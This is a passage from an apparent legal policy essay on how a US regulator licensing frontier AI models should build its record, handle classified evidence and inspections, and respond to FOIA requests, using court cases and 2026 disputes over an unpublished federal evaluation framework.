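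A better reply would be to make the agency record the facts behind the score. A developer can do little to contest a reputation score of 3 out of 10. But if the agency records that the developer reported an incident three weeks late in March, the developer can show that it sent the report on time, or that the agency excused a rival for the same delay.

Events in 2026 give the objection more weight than it had when Mowshowitz wrote. ARI (2026), which wants federal rules for frontier AI, says that the Trump administration regularly prevents model releases on unspecified criteria. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complained in July that no one knew what had made the withheld models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. In early August, according to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for frontier models and declined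 to publish it. None of this proves favouritism, but a developer that suspected it would have no published standard to compare its treatment against.

### Weighing evidence and adding to it

The law distinguishes between an expert who helps a decision-maker understand the evidence and one who adds new evidence. The standard example is *Seacoast Anti-Pollution League v. Costle* (1978), decided by the federal appeals court for New England.

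A New Hampshire power company wanted to pump heated water from its planned Seabrook nuclear plant into the sea. It needed a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and had to show that the heat would not harm marine life. The EPA's regional administrator refused, partly because the company had supplied too little data on the temperatures that local species could tolerate. The company appealed to the head of the EPA, Douglas Costle, who asked a panel of agency scientists to review the case. They reported that the record contained little about these tolerances but the scientific literature contained a good deal. Costle repeated their conclusion and approved the plan.

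The court first held that the permit required formal adjudication, even though the statute provided only for an "opportunity for public hearing". (The same court abandoned that reading in 2006.) The APA therefore confined Costle to the hearing record.

The court then rejected the objectors' argument that Costle should not have consulted the panel of scientists at all. He had to decide highly technical questions outside his own field, and the decision was still his if experts had helped him reach it. But the court sent the case back because the scientists had also used literature that nobody had put in the record. The agency's staff had in effect made up for the company's failure to prove its case, and it made no difference whether the literature really supported the scientists.

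Costle could either reach a new decision without the extra material or hold a hearing at which the parties could question the scientists. He held the hearing and approved the plan again, and the court upheld his decision in 1979. In *Seacoast* the staff's private knowledge had helped the applicant, so the rule also protects people who oppose a licence.

An AI regulator's specialists could therefore explain from the logs of test B that two of the model's failures were near misses, or say that the developer's safety report uses a weak form of attack. Both statements interpret what is already in the record. But a specialist who says that she broke the same safeguard in another company's model last year is adding a fact to the record.

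Expertise is hard to distinguish from evidence outside the record because it consists largely of remembered facts. A specialist who "just knows" that a safeguard will fail is drawing on dozens of earlier tests, and may not be able to separate them from her judgement. In *Seacoast* the distinction was easy to see because the panel had said that it was going outside the record. A workable test for harder cases is whether another competent engineer could follow the specialist's reasoning from the file alone. If not, the regulator should put the missing fact in the file or, in a formal case, take official notice of it and let the applicant reply.

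*Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019) shows how little an expert who testifies may need to disclose. Biestek had applied for disability benefits, and the agency had to decide whether he could do other work. A vocational expert testified that he could work as a bench assembler, with 240,000 jobs nationwide, or as a sorter, with 120,000. When his lawyer asked where the numbers came from, she cited government statistics and her own surveys, but declined to produce the surveys because they were in confidential client files. The judge did not make her produce them, even with the names removed.

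The Supreme Court upheld the decision by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan rejected a rule that testimony can never be substantial evidence if the expert withholds her data. Courts should decide case by case, and may sometimes find that the refusal makes the testimony too weak. Biestek's lawyer could also have asked more about how the expert had collected her data and reached her figures. In dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch objected that the decisive evidence amounted to an expert's conclusion about documents nobody else had seen.

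*Biestek* helps a regulator whose outside auditor won't hand over its test questions, but it supports only limited secrecy. The expert testified in front of Biestek, and his lawyer could question her. The Court was also deciding only the minimum evidence a reviewing judge should accept. A regulator that wants its refusals to be right has reason to ask for the data anyway. In test B, one wrongly counted success would change the result, and asking the tester whether her methods were generally sound would not reveal that mistake.

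### Private advice on first applications

In formal cases, section 554(d) of the APA separates investigators from decision-makers and stops the official who presides at the hearing from privately consulting anyone about a disputed fact. Neither restriction applies to applications for initial licences.

Congress made the exception because it thought deciding a first application was more like making a rule than prosecuting someone. Nobody is accusing the applicant of anything. The main issue is usually a technical prediction about what will happen if the agency grants the license, and the staff who studied the application may be the only people in the agency who understand it. If they couldn't speak to the head of the agency, she would have to decide with less help than the applicant gets from its own engineers.

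For AI, this exception could cover most of the regulator's work. The 2024 bill requires a new permit for each model and each substantial change, so a developer might make a dozen first applications in a year. It is less clear whether an updated version of a licensed model needs an "initial" licence, and the statute should settle this. The separation of functions applies again when the regulator tries to revoke a licence in a formal proceeding. An inspector who built the case for revocation could testify but could not help write the decision.

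*Seacoast* still applies to private advice. The testers may privately tell the decision-maker why six successes out of 20 worry them, but a formal decision can't rest on a seventh success that they mention only in private.

Informal adjudication has no equivalent of section 554(d), so the same person may run the tests, recommend a refusal and sign it. The Supreme Court held in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975) that combining investigation and decision doesn't by itself violate due process, although actual bias could.

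### What the regulator must record in an informal case

The strongest support for the expert view is *PBGC v. LTV* (1990). The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, a federal insurer of pensions, had ordered the steel company LTV to take back responsibility for pension plans the company had underfunded. An appeals court struck the order down, partly because the agency had not told LTV what material it would rely on or given it an adequate chance to answer. The Supreme Court reversed because the APA's minimum requirements for informal adjudication, found mainly in section 555, don't include the disclosure the appeals court had demanded, and judges can't add procedures because they think them fairer. A company that wants to see the evidence therefore has to find a right to it in the Constitution, another statute or the agency's own rules.

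The agency must still give the brief statement of grounds that section 555(e) requires, unless the denial is self-explanatory. The statement can be short. In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), the Comptroller of the Currency, who charters national banks, refused an application to open one. He wrote that he could not reach a favourable conclusion about the need for another bank, and listed the institutions already serving the area with their deposits. The Supreme Court accepted this as a curt but sufficient explanation and told the lower court to review the decision on his existing file. An AI regulator could presumably write a similarly short letter giving only the test score and the limit.

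That letter would satisfy section 555(e), but it wouldn't help the developer much to prepare a second application. The FRONTIER Act would require more detail in emergency orders. The Office of Rep. Trahan says each order would have to state its basis, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. A licensing statute could easily require the same of a refusal.

The file matters because of *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971). Transportation Secretary John Volpe had approved federal money for a motorway through a park in Memphis. The law prohibited this if a feasible and prudent alternative existed, and Volpe had made no formal findings on the point. In court, the government defended his decision with affidavits, which the Supreme Court called after-the-fact rationalisations. The Court sent the case back for review on the full record before him when he decided. It did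 not require formal findings, but it allowed the trial judge to make the officials testify if the file failed to show why he had acted. Judges seldom order this when an agency gave its reasons at the time, so a proper file also protects officials from having to testify.

The *Chenery* rule prevents the regulator from defending a refusal in court on grounds, including its own expertise, that it left out of the decision. In the original case, the SEC had stopped the managers of a utility holding company from benefiting from shares they bought while the company was reorganising. The SEC said it was applying principles laid down by judges. The Supreme Court found in 1943 that those principles didn't go so far, and refused to consider whether the SEC's experience with reorganisations might justify the order instead. The SEC then issued a new decision that reached the same result but relied openly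 on that experience, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

### The specialist's unwritten warning

Suppose that the specialist's warning in item D persuades the head of the agency, who then signs a refusal letter citing only the 30% score. If the developer shows in court that one success in test B was a counting error, the refusal loses its only stated ground, and the agency's lawyers can't defend it by relying on the specialist's warning instead. A judge could ask the agency to explain further what it had decided at the time, but *Camp* and *Overton Park* don't let the agency use that explanation to add a new ground. The agency may lose the case even if its head was right about the safeguards.

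A two- or three-page memorandum would solve most of this. In it, she should identify the safeguard, describe the attack she expects to defeat it, and cite the parts of the safety report and the logs she relies on. She should separate what she has observed from what she predicts. If she is drawing on another company's model, she should say so, because the regulator will have to decide whether it can use that information. The regulator should then give the weakness of the safeguards as a second ground in the refusal letter, and state whether that ground would be enough to refuse the licence without the test score.

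The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines in the United States, already requires its employees to keep a file documenting the basis for each significant decision, including reviews, consultants' opinions and minutes of meetings. The file must also record significant differences of opinion among the staff and how the agency resolved them, and any employee who works on a matter may add a memorandum of her own views. Under such a rule, the specialist could put her warning in the file even if her manager disagreed.

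Specialists may speak less freely when they expect an applicant's lawyers to read every doubt, and American law makes some allowance for this. In *Oceana v. Ross* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington held that an agency may leave privileged internal deliberations out of the record it gives a court. The regulator could therefore keep an early draft of her memorandum private. But if it makes her prediction a ground for refusal, it has to state the prediction and the facts behind it somewhere the court can see them. Under *PBGC*, the regulator in an informal case could still wait until the refusal to tell the developer about them. A careful regulator would send its reasoning earlier, because the developer might then replace the weak safeguard.

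### Inspections and inspectors' notes

Inspections give the regulator evidence that the developer did not prepare. For example, a developer may state in its safety report that only eight employees can copy the model's weights, but an inspector who checks the access list may find forty names.

In the United States, an inspector may need a warrant to enter a business. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a workplace safety inspector visited an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho that the agency had selected without receiving a complaint. The owner refused to let him into the working area. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution entitled the owner to demand a warrant, although the statute allowed inspections without one. The inspector could get a warrant without evidence of a crime by showing that the agency had chosen the business under a neutral plan. A judge could issue the warrant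 without telling the owner, so the inspection could still be a surprise.

Businesses in closely regulated industries get less protection from warrantless searches. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police searched a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant, under a state law on dismantling vehicles, and found stolen cars. The Court approved the law because the state had a substantial interest in preventing car theft, surprise inspections were necessary to serve that interest, and the statute gave owners notice of inspections and limited their time, place and scope. A licensing law for frontier AI could probably meet those conditions if Congress drafted it carefully, but it is less clear that the industry would count as closely regulated. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court refused to treat hotels as closely regulated, and noted that it had recognised only four such industries: liquor, firearms,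 mining and junkyards. Frontier AI is more dangerous than running a hotel, but it has no long history of close regulation.

Congress could also make access a condition of the licence. US nuclear operators must let inspectors examine their premises and records, and give resident inspectors the same immediate access that regular plant employees have. Until a court rules on a similar condition for AI, an inspector turned away by a developer would be wise to get a warrant.

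If the inspection in item C was lawful, the regulator can use the notes, and in an informal case it just adds them to the file. It is less certain whether the regulator can use notes from an unlawful inspection. In 1984 the Supreme Court declined to exclude illegally obtained evidence from deportation hearings, but that decision doesn't settle the rule for licences. The APA's hearing rules don't apply to some formal cases that rest solely on inspections or tests.

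The notes will carry more weight if the inspector wrote them on the day and separated observations from conclusions. The developer can check "Forty accounts could download the weights at 2.15 p.m." but not "Security culture poor." Under the APA, anyone an agency compels to submit data is entitled to a copy of it, but this right doesn't cover the inspector's own notes. FDA inspectors avoid much of this problem by giving the company a written list of their significant observations when they finish, and the company can reply to it. An AI inspector could do the same with almost no extra work.

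The European Union relies on requests for documents and access to models. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over its technical documentation and any further information needed to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model if those documents are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and can demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access or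 supplying misleading information. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply.

Neither article provides for unannounced visits to a developer's offices. The Commission could produce something like test B, with better access to the model than most outside testers get. Producing item C would be much harder, and the Commission would have to rely on documents for matters such as who can access the weights.

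The British government proposed a more direct power in October 2026, when it tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would give officials wide latitude to inspect developers, test their products and order them to run their own tests. Companies that didn't comply could face sanctions. The clause would apply to developers anywhere in the world. For instance, if a British energy company used a foreign model, the bill could cover both the model and its developer as a critical supplier.

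Smith opposes the clause, and complains that the government introduced it at the last substantive stage for amendments, with perhaps one day for debate. She also notes that Britain depends on American and Chinese models. She cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Those figures predate the clause, so they don't measure its effect, but they do suggest that a foreign developer could delay or withhold a release in Britain rather than admit inspectors. A British regulator may therefore have less leverage than one in Washington, which can refuse a licence that an American company badly needs.

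## The view that security-sensitive evidence may be withheld from the applicant

An intelligence agency that learns of an attempt to steal a model's weights may agree to tell the regulator only if the regulator doesn't tell the developer. If the regulator can rely only on evidence the developer has seen, the agency has little reason to share what it knows, and the regulator has to decide on the licence without knowing about the attempt.

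The most familiar reason for secrecy is to protect sources. Suppose that, according to item F, a foreign group tried to copy the weights on 14 May through a contractor's account. Perhaps only five people knew of the plan. If the group learns what the government knows, it can work out who talked or which of its phones is being tapped. Details that look harmless can also expose a source. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court let the agency withhold the names of institutions that had taken part in its mind-control research, because a reader might use them to identify individual researchers.

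Test evidence can also be dangerous to disclose. The log of a successful attack on a model's safeguards is nearly a set of instructions for repeating it. A test of knowledge about biological weapons, with its marked answers, could show a reader where earlier attempts went wrong. The developer could also train its next model on the questions, and the regulator would then need a new test.

The developer may not be able to keep a secret either. Foreign intelligence services have strong reasons to recruit its employees, and if item F concerns an insider, the suspect might be among the people who read the regulator's letter. But the developer also has to stop the next attempt, and if the regulator tells it nothing, the contractor's account may stay open. The case for withholding names and methods is therefore much stronger than the case for withholding the fact that someone tried to get in.

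### How American courts have treated secret evidence

Most of the leading cases come from the federal appeals court in Washington. *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001) concerned two linked Iranian opposition groups that the Secretary of State had designated as foreign terrorist organisations. The designation froze their money in American banks, barred their members from the country and made it a crime to give them material support. Under the statute, the Secretary compiled the file in private and gave the groups no hearing before the decision. They could challenge the decision in court afterwards, but could not see the classified part of the file.

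The National Council had an office in Washington and claimed an interest in a small bank account, so the court held that the Constitution protected it. The court applied the *Mathews* factors and required the Secretary to warn a group before designating it, show it the unclassified material behind the proposal and let it reply in writing. The Secretary could postpone the warning by showing that early notice would harm national security or foreign policy. The court did not require the Secretary to disclose anything classified. It also left the designations in force while the groups prepared their replies, so their money stayed frozen.

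*Jifry v. FAA* (2004) is the closest of these cases to licensing. The Federal Aviation Administration revoked two Saudi pilots' American certificates after the Transportation Security Administration judged the pilots to be security threats. The pilots could reply in writing, and a senior official reviewed the whole file from the beginning, but the pilots never saw the classified evidence behind the assessment. They argued that they could not answer an accusation without knowing what it was.

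The court assumed that the pilots had due process rights and held that they had received enough process. It read the classified evidence privately and found that the evidence supported the revocations. The judges thought a foreign pilot's interest in keeping an American certificate for flying abroad mattered far less than keeping terrorists out of cockpits.

The government lost in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought several wind farm projects in Oregon near US Navy training airspace. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which screens foreign purchases for security risks, reviewed the deal, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects. Ralls had met officials and answered their questions, but they had not shown it any of the evidence.

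A statute prevented the court from reviewing the President's decision, but the court could still review the procedure. It held that Ralls owned property, and that the government could not take it without telling the company what it proposed to do, showing it the unclassified evidence and letting it respond. CFIUS had let Ralls speak but had not told the company what it needed to rebut. The court added that the President did not have to reveal his thinking on sensitive security questions.

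In *China Telecom (Americas) v. FCC* (2022), a US court upheld the Federal Communications Commission's decision to revoke a Chinese state-owned company's authorisation to provide telephone services in the United States. The FCC feared that the Chinese government could use the company to spy on or disrupt American communications, and it found that the company had broken earlier security promises. The company had answered in writing but wanted a live hearing, and the court held that written submissions were enough. The government also had classified evidence, but the FCC had concluded that the unclassified evidence was sufficient, and the court relied on the unclassified evidence in upholding the decision.

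The Supreme Court also avoided secret evidence in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). The government filed classified material to defend a law that would ban the video app unless its Chinese owner sold it, but the Court upheld the law on the public record alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that he was glad the Court had not considered evidence hidden from TikTok and its lawyers. The case was a free speech challenge to an Act of Congress, so it doesn't determine what an agency must show a licence holder.

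### What the regulator has to show, and when

Together, the cases support a rule that before a regulator acts against a company with a protected interest, such as an existing licence, it must say what it proposes to do, hand over the unclassified evidence it is relying on, and let the company reply in writing. The regulator may show classified evidence only to the court. It may delay notice if it can show that the warning itself would do harm, but it can't assume this in every case.

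The timing of disclosure matters as much as its content. In 2010, the same appeals court heard another case involving one of the Iranian groups, the People's Mojahedin, which had asked the Secretary of State to lift its designation. The Secretary let the group see the unclassified file only after refusing the request. The court sent the case back because the group had received the file too late to influence her decision.

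The court also admitted in 2010 that its terrorist designation cases had left open the large question of whether the government could designate a group when the secret evidence was essential, because the unclassified evidence had been enough in each earlier case. *Jifry* goes further, since the court did rely on evidence it read in private. But the pilots in that case had an unusually weak interest. An American developer could lose billions of dollars and would probably get a more sympathetic hearing.

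Judges avoid relying on secret evidence by reading the unclassified part of the file first and stopping there if it supports the decision. A regulator can make this easier by writing its decision so that the unclassified grounds are enough to support it, as the FCC did. The court then doesn't have to rule against someone on evidence that person has never seen. But, as under the strict rule, nobody can tell whether the secret evidence influenced the official.

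A judge who reads the secret evidence can assess whether the report supports the conclusion and whether its author seems careful, but she is unlikely to know whether a reported theft was actually the developer's own security exercise.

These cases protect a first-time applicant less, because its due process claim is weaker. If the regulator decides the application by informal adjudication, the applicant may not see even the unclassified evidence until after the refusal, under *PBGC v. LTV*. Congress could fix this by writing the *Ralls* requirements into the licensing statute for every applicant.

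Congress should also state explicitly whether the regulator may use secret evidence. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), an aeronautical engineer lost his security clearance, and then his job, because officials relied on statements from people he never got to question. The Supreme Court ruled for him because neither Congress nor the President had clearly authorised such a procedure, and it did not decide whether the Constitution forbade it. If a statute only requires the regulator to "consider all relevant information", its use of secret evidence could face the same objection.

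### The intelligence report in item F

The regulator should first find out how much of item F is classified. American agencies normally mark classified documents paragraph by paragraph, so a secret report may contain unclassified passages. Under the reasoning in *Ralls*, the developer should get any unclassified passage the regulator relies on. The intelligence agency might also agree to release a sentence or two, such as a statement that the government has reason to believe someone tried to copy the weights in May.

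The official should then decide, before reading F if possible, whether the other evidence justifies a refusal. In the invented case it probably does, so the regulator could disclose that evidence, consider the applicant's reply and refuse on those grounds. It could put F in a sealed annex for the court and state in the decision that it would have refused without F.

That statement has to be true. If the developer finds a counting error in test B, the regulator may realise that it really relied on F. It would then have to defend a decision based on secret evidence, with *Jifry* as its best authority. The Supreme Court does not appear to have approved such a decision for an ordinary domestic licence.

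F may not prove much anyway. An attempted theft shows that somebody wants the weights, which is probably true of every frontier model. It is weak evidence that the developer's security is bad, and a failed attempt could even suggest that it is good. F would be more important if it described a successful theft or a spy still working at the company. The regulator might then have to act before it could fully explain its decision, and the courts' exception for harmful notice would help it.

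None of the five cases generally requires the government to offer a gist, a security-cleared advocate or a court order that restricts who may read a document.

### Evidence that is sensitive but not classified

Courts have allowed only classified evidence to be withheld, so the regulator must disclose a great deal of other sensitive material. The rival's test results in item E are confidential but not classified. The same may be true of the logs of an attack that anyone could repeat against the model, or an inspector's sketch of the developer's server rooms. Officials often label such documents "controlled unclassified information", which means staff must handle them carefully, but courts don't give them the same protection as classified evidence.

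*Fares v. Smith* (2018) gives the regulator some support for withholding sensitive evidence. The Treasury had imposed sanctions on people it accused of laundering drug money, and withheld unclassified but sensitive law enforcement material from them. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., accepted summaries of the material because they told the targets enough about the accusations to respond. A regulator could try summarizing a dangerous attack log in the same way, but a summary that leaves out how testers counted a success wouldn't help the developer find a mistake in test B.

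A regulator might try to have the evidence classified instead, but Executive Order 13526 (2009) limits what officials can classify. The information must generally belong to the government or be under its control, and fall within certain categories, such as intelligence sources, weapons of mass destruction or weaknesses in systems important to national security. An official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. The order also forbids officials to classify information to hide mistakes, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition.

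The regulator could therefore get its own test logs classified more easily than the developer's safety report. Nuclear weapons design is an exception, because a separate statute restricts that information regardless of who wrote it. But judges seldom overrule an official who says that disclosure would harm national security. This is a concern for a licensing system, because the developer's right to see evidence then depends largely on a decision by the government, which is the other party to the dispute.

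### The secret framework under Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration's review of frontier models in 2026 raised this problem outside a licensing system. The order, published in the Federal Register, created a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the result to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model", and the agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The order also created a voluntary framework for working with developers, which it does not describe as classified.

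Under the framework, a developer can ask whether the model it is building is covered. If it is, the government gets 30 days of access before the developer releases the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer can help choose. These organisations get the model early, mainly to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order gives developers no right they could enforce against the government, so a company that volunteers its model can't rely on the order in court if officials withhold the results from it.

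Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework. On 4 August, the White House briefed a larger group, which Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists as Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Those present could not scan or photograph the document, according to a September report, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so they had to rely largely on memory. Companies that were not invited still did not know what the framework said, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that most open-source developers had missed the preview.

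Some of the framework's contents leaked on the day of the briefing. People who had heard about the meetings told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework covered only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but didn't clearly define either condition. The government would keep submitted models in high-security environments and log who used them, and officials from several agencies would take part in the review. They encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

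### Why the White House kept it unpublished

In early August, a White House official told Axios that the framework was complete. The official didn't claim it was classified, and said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that the secrecy was defended on grounds of national security and because the document was still evolving. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* reported a narrower argument from the White House, that parts of the evaluation had to stay secret and that some tests could contain classified information.

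The narrower argument is better, because a developer that knew the exact questions in a hacking test could train a model to fail them. But Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, though none to hide how the programme works. That the document is still evolving is a weak excuse for withholding it, since agencies publish rules and amend them all the time. A company would have more trouble following a changing rule if it had seen it only once, in a meeting, and had no copy.

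On 1 September, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records, subject to exemptions. Allen (2026) complained in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the administration was choosing, without oversight, which companies could release products and which customers could get them. The government produced 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought the pages revealed the framework only "very partly".

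The government then changed its position, or at least its explanation. On 30 October it refused to release any of the 30 records it had found under a narrowed request, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* described this as a refusal despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The records were:

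| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs about trusted partners, June to September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 is for properly classified information, and the government wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Exemption 3 covers material that another statute keeps secret, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 protects confidential business information, and the government relied on it because officials had drawn the names of the trusted partners from companies' customer lists. Exemption 5 protects internal deliberations, presidential communications and legal advice.

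The claim under Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The official may have spoken imprecisely, the document may include the NSA's classified threshold, or the government may have classified the document later. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a record after someone has requested it, but only document by document and under the direction of a senior official. If the classification is valid, Exemption 1 is probably the government's strongest argument.

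Exemption 5 seems to offer weaker grounds for withholding the framework itself. In *NLRB v. Sears* (1975), the Supreme Court distinguished advice given before a decision from the rules an agency applies, which the exemption doesn't protect. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation made a similar point to Mitchell when he called final agency decisions "textbook public records". The government can reply that the framework came from the White House and that the arrangement is voluntary. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of the exemptions as of early November.

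The names of the trusted partners should get more protection than the method for choosing them. Thieves could use a public list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking model to look for the least careful one, but they couldn't use the selection criteria that way.

### The critics' case

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because no developer could safely assume it was free to decline after the government restricted Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June. Two weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, although it had planned an open release. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that outsiders cannot tell a justified restriction from a political one. It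 gives a hypothetical example in which the administration secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a model and leaves out the Democrats. It wants Congress to require disclosure and judicial review whenever a president restricts a model.

A voluntary scheme makes the *Ralls* rule hard to use. Ralls could challenge an order to sell its property, but a developer that postpones a release at an official's request may have no order to challenge. The government would then not have to show it the unclassified evidence.

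In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (Tech Policy Press), De Mooy (2026) concedes that pre-release review is reasonable and that some technical details of the benchmark should stay classified. She points to export controls, under which the government published the encryption key lengths and computing speeds that triggered its rules but kept its assessment methods secret. For AI, it could publish the kinds of capability that lead to a review and the standard of evidence it applies, so that developers could predict before training ends whether their models would be covered.

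She also wants developers to receive a written explanation of the evidence and reasoning behind an unfavourable decision, with narrow redactions for national security, and a right of appeal to another authority. If the review period runs out, the developer should be free to release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and states its basis. Her proposal is close to the *Ralls* rule but would also apply to first-time applicants.

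De Mooy is right to distinguish the test from the rule, and the five cases fit that distinction. They concerned secret evidence about particular people or companies, and none approved a secret standard. FOIA itself requires agencies to publish their general rules in the Federal Register, and agencies normally can't use an unpublished rule against someone who had no actual notice of it. It is doubtful whether this applies to a voluntary framework, but it would certainly apply to a licensing regulator. The regulator in the invented case could keep F secret, and perhaps some of the questions in test B, but it would have to publish the 25% limit.

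The dispute was still going on in December. By then, the administration had named Kirsten Davies of the Defense Department to succeed Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director who implemented the June order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) revealed in November that the government's small AI testing centre had stopped publishing its research and that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

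The administration has turned to a separate voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, which six companies signed in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January. None of the milestones it listed would require the government to publish the framework or show a developer the evidence against its model.

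## The view that the public should see the evidence

An applicant that reads the regulator's file will look for mistakes that hurt its application, but it has no reason to point out those that help. Suppose the model in the invented application had scored 5 out of 20 in test B, but only because a tester had recorded a successful attack as a failure. The model would pass, and the regulator might well grant the licence. The developer would be the only outsider with the logs, and it would probably not report the mistake.

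Most of the people a wrong approval would harm take no part in the licensing case. A developer that loses money because it was wrongly refused a licence can sue. But a hospital might lose its computer systems because of a wrong approval, and it would probably never have seen the regulator's evidence. Advocates of publication therefore want the regulator to publish its evidence, with exceptions, whether it grants or refuses the licence.

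Medicine offers good evidence that outsiders find problems once they can read a regulator's files. In a 2008 *New England Journal of Medicine* paper, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of 74 antidepressant trials with what medical journals had published about them. Anyone who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, whereas the FDA had judged 51% positive.

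Outsiders have started to check AI developers in a similar way, with much less material. Google's published safety framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Model Republic, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro. This was a weak answer, but Model Republic could ask the question only because Google had published its framework.

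Publication also makes favouritism easier to detect. A reader with twenty published decisions to compare, rather than a single refusal, could see that the regulator had accepted a weak safeguard from one company and refused another company for the same weakness. Outsiders can't make that comparison under the unpublished federal framework.

### What the Freedom of Information Act requires

FOIA gives the public its main right to a federal regulator's records. A requester doesn't have to give a reason, and the agency must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. If the agency refuses, a judge decides afresh whether the exemption applies and the agency has the burden of proof, which makes the review much tougher than the one available to an applicant who is refused a license.

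Exemption 1 would protect the intelligence report (F) if it is properly classified. Exemption 5 would protect the specialist's memorandum (D) while it is only advice, but not once the agency head expressly adopts it as a ground for refusal. Developers will care most about Exemption 4, which covers only confidential business information that the government obtained from someone else. It would protect much of the developer's safety report (A) and nearly all of the rival's test results (E).

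For decades, courts generally asked whether disclosing information that a company had been required to submit would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), a case that began when the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each participating store received in food stamps. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. Three justices would also have required proof of genuine harm to the business.

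A developer can now keep a safety report secret more easily because it need not persuade a court that a competitor would profit from reading it. But a 2016 law still lets agencies withhold records only if they foresee harm to an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court in New York interpreted this harm as harm to the company's commercial or financial interests. It ruled against the journalist who wanted the records because the FDA and the drug company had shown such harm.

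### The Trade Secrets Act and *Chrysler v. Brown*

FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but don't require it to. For business information, however, the Trade Secrets Act usually forbids disclosure. A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets or similar confidential information without legal authority commits a crime and can lose her job and be imprisoned for up to a year. Courts have held that the Act covers at least as much as FOIA's Exemption 4. So an official who thinks the public should know about a weak safeguard can't simply post the developer's report online.

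The developer can also go to court before the release. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the carmaker tried to stop the government from releasing reports about its employment of women and minorities, which it had to file as a defence contractor. The Supreme Court held that FOIA gave Chrysler no right to secrecy, and that the company could not sue under the Trade Secrets Act, which is a criminal statute. But Chrysler could ask a court under the APA to set aside the decision to release the reports as contrary to law. The government argued that Labor Department regulations authorised the release, but the Court disagreed because the regulations did not rest on an adequate grant of power from Congress.

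Since 1987, an executive order has generally required agencies to warn a company before releasing information that the company has marked as confidential, so the developer would have time to sue.

### Publishing the developer's safety report

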